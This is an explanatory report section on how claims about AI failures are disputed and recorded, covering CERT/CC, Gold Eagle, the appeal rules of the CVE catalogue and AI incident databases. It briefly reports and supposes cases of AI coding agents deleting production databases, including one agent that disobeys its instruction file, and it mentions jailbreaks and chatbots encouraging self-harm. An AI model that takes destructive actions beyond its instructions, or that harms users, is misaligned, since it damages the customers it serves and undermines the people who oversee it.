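The institute launched a separate AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023, and it was fully operational by October. The team concentrates on AI systems used by defence and national security organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It counts ordinary software bugs, weaknesses in the model itself, and flaws that let an attacker combine the two as vulnerabilities. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice without any attacker involved, the failure does not clearly fit any of these categories.

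The team has since become easier for outsiders to reach. Reports filed through FLARE-AI, the common reporting form, can now go to VINCE, where staff from CERT/CC and the AI team review them together. The staff can arrange disclosure, publish a note or issue a CVE record. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team's work, told Carnegie Mellon University that a reporter may find a problem in one product without checking whether other companies' products have the same weakness. CERT/CC can check this and warn all the companies at once.

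CERT/CC could have helped after PocketOS lost its database by sending one draft note to Cursor, Anthropic and Railway and publishing their replies. Each company would have had to respond to the same description of events. But if each had blamed the other two, the note would have recorded the disagreement without resolving it.

Reaching customers is harder with AI than with ordinary software. Cattell and colleagues point out that the CVE system names products in a standard way, so an organisation can quickly check whether it uses an affected one. Customers of a hosted AI model often can't tell which version they have, and a dental clinic may not know that its booking software was written with an AI agent's help. CERT/CC could therefore publish an accurate note about the agent's developer without the people most likely to lose data realising that it concerned them.

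AI developers may also dispute what counts as a repair. Fixing a model can mean retraining it, changing its design or, as with OLMo at DEF CON, only changing its documentation. Cylance's patch took three days, but people could have argued for years over whether it was sufficient. In AI cases, CERT/CC would do well to set a date for retesting when it sets the publication date, so that a developer's claim to have fixed the problem isn't accepted without a test.

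### Sharing networks for AI companies

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a hub through which organisations in one sector, such as banking or water supply, exchange warnings about threats. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, three federal bodies were to set one up for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. IT-ISAC, the existing centre for information technology companies, objected in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In February 2026 a CISA official said the AI centre was still in development and that the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

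The government moved faster on a narrower project, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House created it through an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and it was later named Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, and it had begun taking reports by July, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning, discover and validate vulnerabilities, and set priorities for repairing them. Companies take part voluntarily.

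Gold Eagle's job is close to adjudication, because validating a vulnerability means deciding that it is real. But the government has said very little about how the clearinghouse will work, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and has not explained what happens when a developer rejects a validated report. The clearinghouse also handles software vulnerabilities found using AI, not AI systems that misbehave, so it would not cover the dental firm's claim unless the agent had an ordinary security bug.

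Leadership is also unsettled. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, and its parent department was supposed to help create the AI centre, but CISA was not on a White House AI task force that autumn. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' view that this absence could hamper work with the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an overview from the law firm Wiley, describes state and private sharing schemes that were appearing at the same time.

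The largest AI developers have their own network, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The agreement is among companies, so a customer with a complaint has no standing under it.

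| Body | Can an outsider bring a claim? | Can developers block publication? | Has it contradicted a developer or member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Yes, about any product | No, but they can add a statement | Yes, over Cylance's patch |
| FIRST | No, it has no process for judging claims | It issues standards, not findings | Not on a technical claim; it suspended Huawei for legal reasons |
| Planned AI-ISAC | Plans describe companies and agencies only | No public rules | Still in development in February 2026 |
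| Gold Eagle | Yes, for software vulnerabilities | No public rules | No known case |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Members share in confidence | No known case |

Confidential sharing lets a company tell its rivals about a weakness that it would never announce to the public. If a jailbreak works on several members' models, one warning could lead all of them to fix it. But the members choose what to share, and a developer that denies a failure has no reason to report it. Smaller companies that build products on the members' models don't take part. If the dental agent's developer privately warned the other members that agents can misuse administrator keys, their models might improve within weeks. The dental firm would still have a letter saying that the agent had worked as designed, and it would have to go to CERT/CC or publish its own account to put its side on the record.

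## Appeals and disputed entries in the CVE catalogue

Few fields have rules for contested technical claims as detailed as those of the CVE catalogue. When a product's maker and a reporter disagree about a vulnerability, either can appeal through several levels of review. If they still disagree, the entry can stay in the catalogue, publicly marked as disputed, so that both sides are on record.

### Who decides first

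According to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), nearly 500 organisations can issue CVE entries as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Some are researchers, national response teams or bug bounty platforms, but many make the products they rule on. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, the CNA whose scope best fits a reported problem, often the product's maker, has a "right of first refusal".

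In the rules, "MUST" marks a duty, "SHOULD" a recommendation and "MAY" a free choice. The definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Like the Software Engineering Institute's definition, it also covers whatever allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". When a maker decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs "SHOULD agree with this determination". The rules contain no matching recommendation to accept a maker's denial. This difference is sensible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product and an obvious reason to deny a real one.

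Under the rules, CNAs are "expected to exercise discretion and judgment" on matters such as how much evidence is enough, whether a behaviour violates an implicit policy, and when to escalate a dispute. They should consult others in unusual cases. A CNA that still can't decide after an honest effort "SHOULD err on the side of assignment", so that people at least have a common number under which to discuss the problem. The section on disputes begins "It is expected that there will be disagreement". Anyone, including people outside the programme, "MAY dispute the determination, assignment, or content" of an entry.

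If a reported vulnerability is already public and the maker refuses to issue an entry or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that it does, it must have another CNA issue an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the problem is still private and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the reporter must use the dispute process instead. Reporters can therefore get a faster review by publishing before there is a fix, which gives them a reason to skip a waiting period like CERT/CC's.

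A maker can also take longer than 72 hours after receiving a report, because the August rules don't say when the period starts. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026), which oversees the programme, discussed a case in which a maker had not regarded a researcher's report as a vulnerability. According to its minutes, the clock should start only when somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists, not when the report arrives. If so, a maker could consider a report for weeks without missing the deadline.

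A maker can lose its right of first refusal if reporters must accept terms that interfere with issuing and publishing an entry to request an identifier. The reporter may then go to another CNA. This could happen to an AI developer that was a CNA and took reports only through a bounty programme with a strict secrecy clause.

### From the CNA to the Council of Roots

In its first dispute policy, the CVE Program (2022) set out four levels of appeal.

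| Level | Who fills it | Role in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| CNA | The maker, or another organisation that issued the entry | Reviews the complaint first; can change the entry or refuse |
| Root | For example, the software company Red Hat | Reviews the CNA's decision |
| Top-Level Root | MITRE or CISA, each with its own hierarchy | Reviews the Root's decision |
| Council of Roots | The Roots jointly | Chooses which cases to hear; no appeal from its decision |

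Under that policy, the complainant sent written reasons to the CNA, which had three working days to acknowledge them and five more to decide. The CNA could take longer, but if an extension exceeded 15 working days, the complainant could go to the next level, where the same procedure started again. Without extensions, all four levels took up to 32 working days, or a little over six weeks. If the Council declined a case, the Top-Level Root's decision stood.

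Version 2.0 replaced this policy on 2 July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules* (2025), so the 2022 deadlines may no longer apply. In February 2025 the CVE Board (2025) heard that the drafters were concentrating on disputes over the rule that CNAs are to issue an identifier when they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within their scope that is, or will soon be, public. The draft went back for more work that spring because a Board member objected, according to the Board's April minutes. By 25 June the drafters had finished, with three new terms for the programme's glossary, and the Board was voting on the result. Later events suggest that the policy's main structure survived. Top-Level Roots still hear appeals, and entries can still carry both sides' views.

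MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, is the CVE programme's Secretariat, a Top-Level Root and a CNA of last resort, which issues entries when no other CNA will. If MITRE upholds a reporter's appeal as Top-Level Root, it can issue the entry itself despite the maker's refusal. According to MITRE, such cases are common when a maker uses a "bug bar", a level of risk below which it issues no identifiers. Once the maker has confirmed its refusal, MITRE handles the dispute as an ordinary request and ranks it against everything else in the queue.

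A maker's refusal can be overturned. In the case the Board discussed in January 2026, a second CNA took up the researcher's complaint, MITRE opened an email thread between the two sides, and the second CNA eventually published the entry. Alec Summers of MITRE has told CyberScoop that the dispute policy helps stop makers from hiding vulnerabilities. The January case supports his claim, but outsiders can't easily find out how typical it is. The minutes identify the parties only as CNA1 and CNA2, and participants complained that relying on email made it hard to track the history of individual cases. A reporter is therefore unlikely to learn how reviewers ruled on a similar problem.

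The Board can withdraw CNA status for serious or repeated breaches of the rules, though a message from a Root may be enough. In April 2025 the CVE Board heard about a CNA that had issued identifiers for vulnerabilities other CNAs had already numbered. The CNA promptly rejected the duplicates when its Root contacted it. This was an easy case because the CNA had no reason to defend the duplicates, whereas a maker that has told its customers their software is safe has more to lose by conceding a dispute.

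### What the disputed tag does

In the typical case the 2022 policy gives for the "disputed" tag, a researcher claims to have found a vulnerability, the maker replies that the product is working as intended, and there is too little information to prove either right. A CNA can tag the entry and leave it in the catalogue. Under the current rules, whoever adds the tag must explain the dispute in the entry, and programme members must show both the tag and the explanation wherever they display the entry. Some entries have the tag from the day of publication.

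Three Board members explain in the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags* that a disputed entry remains published and that its tag can be temporary or indefinite. A rejected entry, by contrast, no longer stands as a record of a vulnerability.

The disputed tag doesn't show whether a maker has strong evidence against a claim or just dislikes the publicity, or whether anyone independent has tested the claim. At a meeting on 29 October 2025, the CVE Board described the catalogue as "attestation based", meaning that an entry rests on somebody's statement that the vulnerability exists. Members suggested marking separately whether anyone had validated the claim. That would help customers more than a second kind of disputed tag, because a claim nobody has checked calls for a different response from one that two teams have checked and disagree about.

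Earlier that month the CVE Board had considered entries that stay disputed permanently. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make the final decision. Others preferred to show both views and let users respond according to their own circumstances. Showing both views works for a bank whose security engineers can read the two explanations and test the product. A dental clinic would benefit more from a ruling, since nobody there can judge which explanation is better.

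Tod Beardsley, who sits on the Board, counted disputed entries for runZero on 7 January 2026. The shares below come from his counts.

| Year in the identifier | All entries | Still disputed | Rejected after a dispute | Known disputes as a share of all entries | Share of known disputes that ended in rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 | 0.46% | 12% |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 | 0.48% | 44% |
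| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 | 0.34% | 13% |

Beardsley calls 2024 the outlier but doesn't explain it. A single CNA could produce a jump of that size by withdrawing a large batch of entries. He suggests that disputes may be rare because the process deters people, or because most entries are basically sound. He also mentions, less seriously, a conspiracy among CNAs to suppress complaints.

The counts are not enough to determine which explanation is right. They omit every dispute in which a maker refused to issue an entry and won, because there is no entry to tag, and they omit entries that lost the tag after the two sides agreed on a correction. Entries from 2025 also had less time to attract complaints than those from 2023.

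Most published entries that are later withdrawn were never tagged as disputed. CNAs rejected 103 entries from 2025 after publishing them, and 85 of those had never had the tag. The last column also does not give the chance that a disputed claim is false. An entry can keep its tag for years because both sides have stopped arguing, which is not evidence for either side.

### Curl as maker and first judge

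Curl's maintainers are the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for their own program. Their first dispute arrived on 10 February 2026, according to Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026). They had published 57 CVE entries by the time he wrote the post, after the dispute had ended.

The dispute concerned certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. A wildcard certificate for *.example.com covers addresses such as shop.example.com. Some versions of curl wrongly accepted the wildcard certificate when a user tried to connect to ".example.com", with nothing before the dot. The maintainers agreed this was a bug, fixed it on 8 December 2025 and added tests to stop it from returning.

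The maintainers refused to issue an identifier because an attack needed several unlikely conditions. They call a risk this small "lower than LOW". The internet's naming system doesn't allow a name that begins with a dot, so somebody would have to add the name to the computer's own address file or use a similar workaround. The connection would then have to reach an impostor's server that held the matching wildcard certificate.

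Stenberg also objected that an unnecessary entry creates needless work. He estimates that curl's library has about thirty billion installations, and security teams around the world have to check and update their copies after each new entry. In the terms of the earlier formula, he thinks *F*, the harm from endorsing a bad claim, is very large here and *D*, the harm from dismissing a good one, is close to zero. But the definition of a vulnerability sets no minimum likelihood, and the reporter could reasonably argue that a program breaks an implicit security policy whenever it accepts the wrong certificate.

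The reporter took the case to MITRE. The curl maintainers explained their decision in February. MITRE asked for the reasons again on 28 May and 15 June, and each time the maintainers sent much the same answer with a link to the public discussion. MITRE ruled for curl on 24 June, 134 days after the dispute reached the project. The 2022 policy had allowed eight working days for each level, not counting extensions.

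In its letter to the reporter, MITRE quoted curl's view that an attack would require a local attacker with privileges, agreed with it and called the decision final. The decision was probably right, because somebody who can already edit the computer's address file gains little from this bug, and the rules advise against treating a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The letter's explanation was less satisfactory. It repeated curl's reason without answering the reporter's argument, so the reporter could not tell whether MITRE had examined the bug or simply trusted curl.

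Curl's openness made up for some of this. Anyone who doubted the ruling could read the code, the original report and the maintainers' debate. The two sides also agreed on what the program did and disagreed only about how to label it.

### Dnsmasq and Kamailio, where an outsider issued the entries

A software maker that isn't a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has no right of first refusal, and may learn of an entry only after publication. In autumn 2025 VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, issued three entries about dnsmasq, which looks up internet names for small networks, and four about Kamailio, a server for internet phone calls. Johansson (2025) gave the Kamailio project's side in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, a message to a security mailing list.

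VulDB had written to Kamailio's security address, but a core developer took the email for spam and advised colleagues not to click on the links. The email was vague, did not name Kamailio, and came from a server with no visible connection to VulDB. When project members later looked for the evidence, they couldn't download the configuration files needed to reproduce the problem, and the error message was in a language that Johansson didn't understand. He concluded that VulDB had not fully looked into the issue. Under the rules, a CNA should make a reasonable effort to notify the maker. VulDB could say that it had, even though the project learned of the entries from the mailing list.

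Art Manion, a Board member, asked VulDB to mark the dnsmasq entries as disputed, and VulDB instead rejected the entries altogether. At that point the Kamailio entries had no disputed tag, so a customer who looked them up saw only VulDB's account.

VulDB decided the complaint about its own entries, as curl's maintainers had decided the complaint about their own refusal. VulDB's policy is to revoke entries that prove entirely wrong, and anyone who disagrees with its decision can go to MITRE (VulDB, 2025). Asking the original decision-maker first is a quick way to correct an honest mistake, as the dnsmasq case shows, but it works poorly when the CNA has a commercial reason to defend its decision.

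Pedro Sampaio of Red Hat complained in the same exchange that disputes often stay open indefinitely, and that the damage is hard to undo once a claim is public. He suggested a lesser identifier for problems that deserve attention but fall short of a vulnerability. This would lower the stakes, but many disputes would probably shift to which identifier a problem should get. Johansson noted that reporters want to "file a CVE for your CV", and that some companies dispute entries only to protect their brand. He preferred to attach statements from several parties to each entry. This would preserve more of the disagreement than a single tag, though customers would have more to read.

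### Funding and control

In April 2025 Board members received a memo warning that MITRE's work for the programme might be interrupted because its contract with CISA was about to expire. On 16 April the Board heard that the government had acted in time to prevent this. The CVE Foundation's *Ensuring the Longevity of the CVE Program* (2025) called the episode a "funding snafu" and argued that money was only one source of uncertainty about the programme's future.

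The news site The Record reported that the contract is worth $57.8 million and that Board members had asked for its exact terms and received no answer. A member asked again in January 2026, and MITRE, which serves as the Secretariat, replied that it could not provide the contract. The Board members who approve the rules therefore don't know what MITRE, which hears many of the appeals, has promised its funder. CISA also sits on the Board and runs its own branch of the appeals process.

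Nothing indicates that CISA influenced the outcome for curl or dnsmasq. A lapse in funding is the more immediate danger, because it would leave reporters with nobody to hear their appeals. About 90 per cent of the catalogue's material comes from voluntary contributions, so most CNAs could still investigate their own products. But they would lose the staff who maintain the shared system and rule on disagreements.

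Fear of such a lapse may also encourage rival catalogues. In July 2025 the CVE Board discussed one called GCVE, and a member warned that organisations might have to monitor two conflicting sources. Some participants attributed GCVE to worries about the CVE programme's stability, while others pointed out that about 18 national response teams had recently shown interest in joining the CVE programme. A second catalogue would weaken appeals, since a reporter who lost an appeal to MITRE could seek an identifier from the rival.

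Congress has considered giving the programme a firmer legal basis through an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, described in DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026). DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reports that by August, officials were warning lawmakers that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting. A law might prevent another scare over the contract, but it would also tie the catalogue more closely to one government. In June 2025, Board members had discussed seeking money from several governments, partly to protect the programme's neutrality.

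CISA still sponsored the CVE programme in 2026 and was trying to improve the quality of entries as their number surged. According to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), experts complained that CISA's September white paper did not deal with software identifiers, which link an entry to the exact product a customer has installed, and that CISA had not released its baseline measurements. Without a baseline, outsiders will struggle to tell whether entries have improved. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) covers a further CISA framework for the programme, which followed that autumn.

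### AI failures that the rules don't fit

Suppose the developer of the dental firm's agent were a CNA. It would be the first to decide on the firm's report, and the rules would forbid it to refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI. But it could refuse because somebody at the firm had switched off the approval prompt, since CNAs are advised not to count well-documented changes to default settings by an authorised user as vulnerabilities. The firm could reply that its instruction file was an explicit security policy and that the agent had violated it.

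On appeal, MITRE would be in a weaker position than it was with curl, because the agent runs on a hosted model that outsiders can't inspect. Under the 2022 policy, the parties had to document their reasons, but MITRE could not compel the developer to hand over the session record. A ruling that relied on the developer's explanation, as the curl ruling did, would be much harder for outsiders to check.

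The CVE catalogue can include hosted products. It has a tag for services that run only on the provider's computers, and an entry can identify an affected product by date if customers don't know the version. But a developer can repair a hosted model without asking customers to install anything. If the developer keeps the problem private and the reporter agrees to stay quiet, there may never be an entry for other customers to dispute.

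The programme's counting rules also suit ordinary code better than language models. CNAs are supposed to give separate identifiers to problems that a maker can fix independently. If a programmer can correct one function and leave another broken, there are two vulnerabilities. When a developer retrains a model, the new version may resist 300 of 500 known jailbreaks, including some that nobody was trying to fix. A CNA that is unsure whether two problems are independent should issue one identifier. Applied strictly, this rule could put all 500 jailbreaks under one identifier, and a customer could not tell from it which still worked.

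Many AI safeguards work only some of the time, and the rules set no failure rate above which a bypass counts as a vulnerability. CNAs should not treat a way past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective. Cylance could have cited this rule in 2019 and argued that no antivirus program catches everything. Skylight could have answered that its bypass worked on more than 83 per cent of its malicious files, which showed the technique to be ineffective. If the dental agent disobeyed its instruction file in one session out of fifty, two reasonable CNAs could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

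Harms outside security are a simpler case, because the catalogue doesn't cover them. A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, or a hiring model can mark down older applicants, without violating any security policy. In October 2025 the programme's AI working group presented the Board with a draft guide on when problems in AI products should get identifiers. The guide covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models themselves. The catalogue's scope could still widen, because changes in society and technology can create new types of vulnerability, and the programme must consider revising its rules if a consensus forms around a borderline problem.

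Even a successful appeal would give the dental firm only part of what it wants. A catalogue entry describes a weakness in a product so that other customers can protect themselves, but it doesn't establish that the agent deleted a particular database on a particular night. The developer could accept the entry, repair the agent and still deny that the agent caused the clinics to lose their bookings.

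## Incident databases and their editors

An incident database suits the dental firm's complaint better than the CVE catalogue does, because most such databases list events instead of product weaknesses. But their editors can't demand a session record or a hosting log, so they work mainly from what somebody has already published.

Four databases cover AI in general. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects weaknesses in AI systems. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans the news automatically.

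The database sizes below come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) and, for AVID, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

| Database | What it lists | Where entries come from | Size |
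|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near harms | Public submissions, mostly news articles, which editors review | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies, including those about simpler algorithms | Public submissions with links to trusted sources, which AIAAIC reviews | More than 1,500 entries in 2024 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Reports through a public form | About 40 vulnerabilities in early 2025 |
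| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | News articles, which language models classify | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026 |

These totals depend heavily on what each database counts. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reported 905 incidents in AIAAIC in May 2024, while Abercrombie and colleagues counted more than 1,500 entries that summer, probably because they also included "issues".

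AIAAIC also accepts controversies, so an event can qualify without proven harm. It asks for the submitter's real name on its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and promises confidentiality. It is particularly interested in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to the backlash. AVID's form has only six required fields, but Longpre and colleagues found that it doesn't allow anonymous reports either; the AI Incident Database accepts them.

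### How the OECD monitor sorts the news

The OECD monitor relies on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small OpenAI model then discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another OpenAI model writes a title and summary from three of the articles and rates the severity. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model decides whether any describes the same event.

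The OECD's monitor analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. Its methodology gives two figures for how many are added to the monitor, about 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another.

Classifying an event by a majority of articles works badly when the articles share a source. If five outlets rewrite one newspaper's story and two report a denial, the event can remain classified as an incident, by five articles to two, although only one newspaper did any reporting. The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles.

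OpenAI's models also classify stories about OpenAI. Nothing in the methodology suggests that the classifications favour the company, and the OECD could check for bias by running a sample of those stories through another developer's model.

### From submission to publication

Suppose the dental firm's founder writes a public post about the deletion and submits it to the AI Incident Database, which encourages people to submit an event if they are unsure whether it qualifies. The founder enters the post's link, author, dates and full text, and leaves the incident number blank because the event is new.

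An editor then searches for an existing entry under the companies' names, the product and any distinctive phrases. If there isn't one, the editor applies five tests from the database's rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The second version, released in October 2026, requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. At least one source has to support the essential facts.

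The causal test is whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system doesn't have to be the only cause, so the dental firm's careless permissions would not disqualify the event. For evidence, editors prefer a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's own disclosure, followed by independent journalism. They can accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. The first public entry could therefore be based entirely on the founder's account.

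The editor next writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and fills in the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system. Editors must not guess the developer. If the founder's post doesn't name the coding agent, the entry won't either, and other customers of that agent won't know to check their settings. Before publishing, the editor checks the title and description against the main source.

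Many true reports fail these tests. Editors normally reject a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on, a laboratory demonstration of an attack, and an outage that merely annoyed thousands of users. They record some of these as "issues", the database's term for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The database also defines near harm narrowly. An event counts if a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down, because the robot's safeguard worked as designed. By that logic, the dental agent's attempted deletion would not have counted if its own approval prompt had stopped it.

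### What "allegedly" means in a title

Atherton and McGregor base the wording of an incident's title on who has confirmed what. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when the claim comes from a source or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits the event but not wrongdoing, editors state the event directly and qualify only the disputed part. They drop the qualifier when a regulator or court formally finds a violation. After a settlement without an admission, they still describe the underlying wrongdoing as "alleged".

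Under these rules, an editor could state as fact that Amazon Web Services had an outage in December 2025, but would have to write that its coding tool "reportedly" caused the outage, which is a fair summary of the dispute.

The qualifier "allegedly" is less useful as a guide to the strength of the evidence. A claim backed by a complete session record and a claim from one angry customer can both carry it until someone with authority rules on the claim or the company admits what happened. If a developer settles every case, its entries may keep the word permanently.

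### One event or many

Editors attach every report about the same event to one entry. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors add the regulator's notice to the original entry. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm is a "variant". A disinformation campaign and one of its videos can have separate entries if the video has a victim or consequence that people would want to look up.

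The OECD monitor gathers articles for only four days after an event. Later articles are likely to create a separate entry, so a failure that leads to a long lawsuit could be listed several times.

An entry can also cover anything from one person to a large share of a product's users. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two cases of harm, and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries were composite accounts, including one that drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of cases at least five thousandfold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

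### The editors' hard cases

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents to find where their own method worked poorly, and identified four recurring problems.

Some events have no clear start or end. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. Editors could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

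Other failures repeat almost identically. A translation tool can make the same sexist error for thousands of people, and a car model can brake without reason on many roads. Reports often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one crash from another.

An incident can harm society without an identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. The editors listed this case even though it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. They consider such entries the hardest to analyse and compare.

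The last problem is missing facts. Editors cannot get some facts because a company keeps them private, and nobody can get others, for instance because somebody has destroyed the logs. Paeth and colleagues add that judging causation always means guessing what would have happened without the AI.

This last point is correct, but it can make the facts seem harder to establish than they are. In the dental case, existing records would answer most of the factual questions, and an investigator with legal powers could find out more than the editors can.

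The editors' best remedy is a set of labels for the causes of failures. Annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential", quote the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning, so a reader can disagree with one judgement without discarding the whole entry. By the time of the study, annotators had applied these labels to only 188 incidents. A separate set of harm labels, from CSET, covered 214.

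### How often classifiers agree

According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, and others review their work. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural backgrounds. The paper doesn't give a score for agreement between annotators.

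AIAAIC's volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents between February and April 2024. They tracked their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, and rewrote definitions that caused arguments. Abercrombie and colleagues expect the average never to reach 1. An AIAAIC annotator marks a harm as "actual" when the sources explicitly state it occurred, so if the sources are wrong, two annotators can agree perfectly on a harm that never took place.

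*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) reports how well labellers agreed when using a classification of AI security incidents. Three of its authors labelled five incidents, and their agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on an index, averaging 0.71. Language models agreed with the humans at only about 0.55. Five incidents is a very small sample, and the labellers had helped write the categories, so people who hadn't would probably agree less. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the 0.55 figure is a poor guide to current ones. It is more relevant to the OECD monitor, whose published methodology still names GPT-4o and o3-mini.

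All these tests concern labels on events that somebody had already accepted. They don't measure how often two editors would disagree about whether to list an event at all, which matters more to a developer that denies the event happened.

### Denials and withdrawn stories

In 2023 a US Air Force officer described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone turned on its human operator. He later withdrew the story and said it had been a thought experiment. The AI Incident Database's current rules normally exclude both thought experiments and errors that stay inside a test and have no consequences. The story would therefore not have qualified as an incident even if the simulation had taken place, and an editor who required real harm could have rejected it without knowing that it was untrue.

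That protection disappears when the harm is real and only the cause is in doubt, as with the deleted Swedish reality series. On the first day, an editor could reasonably have written that an AI agent "reportedly" deleted it. After TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, the entry would fall under Atherton and McGregor's rule for reversed reporting, under which editors should revise an entry when later reporting undermines a core premise, and may reclassify or remove it if they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved.

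The rule doesn't specify how convincing a denial has to be. Atherton and McGregor warn elsewhere that an institution can be authoritative about its own actions while protecting itself on questions of responsibility. In the TV4 case, an editor would have to weigh two accounts that outsiders can't check. Keeping the entry and adding TV4's finding to the description seems better than deleting the entry. People who remember the headline will search for the story, and if they found no entry, they wouldn't learn that the broadcaster had denied it.

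A developer can publish a statement giving its side, and editors can attach it to the entry as another report. An "incident response" must include a concrete action, such as an investigation, a refund or a recall, so a bare denial does not count. Editors can also comment on what a response lacks. The AI Incident Database gives the example of a Facebook report about removing 610 accounts and 89 pages from a network that had manipulated users, and notes that Facebook did not explain how it would prevent a recurrence.

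The guide tells editors to correct errors transparently, but it sets no deadline and provides no appeal to anyone outside the database. It also has no equivalent of the CVE catalogue's "disputed" tag. Editors express doubt through their wording and, if they wish, a short note. AIAAIC invites complaints through a contact link on its welcome page.

The OECD's method handles late denials worst. Its software writes the summary when an entry is first added to the monitor. A denial that appears three days later may be added to the entry's list of articles without changing the summary, and one that appears after a week may not be added at all.

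### What volunteers do well and badly

An incident database that accepts any public account is better than a legal form with fixed categories for finding harms that nobody anticipated. In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon describe a similar difference between two reports that American banks file. One is a rigid form for transactions above $10,000, which criminals learned to avoid triggering. The other lets banks describe anything suspicious in their own words, which makes it harder to analyse but much better for catching new kinds of crime.

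Frase and Dixon also note that reports from citizens and watchdogs produce inconsistent data that rarely reveal root causes and tend to rise and fall with public interest. The press is a large part of the problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and represented each with a single news article. Agreement among the three may therefore only reflect their reliance on the same news story.

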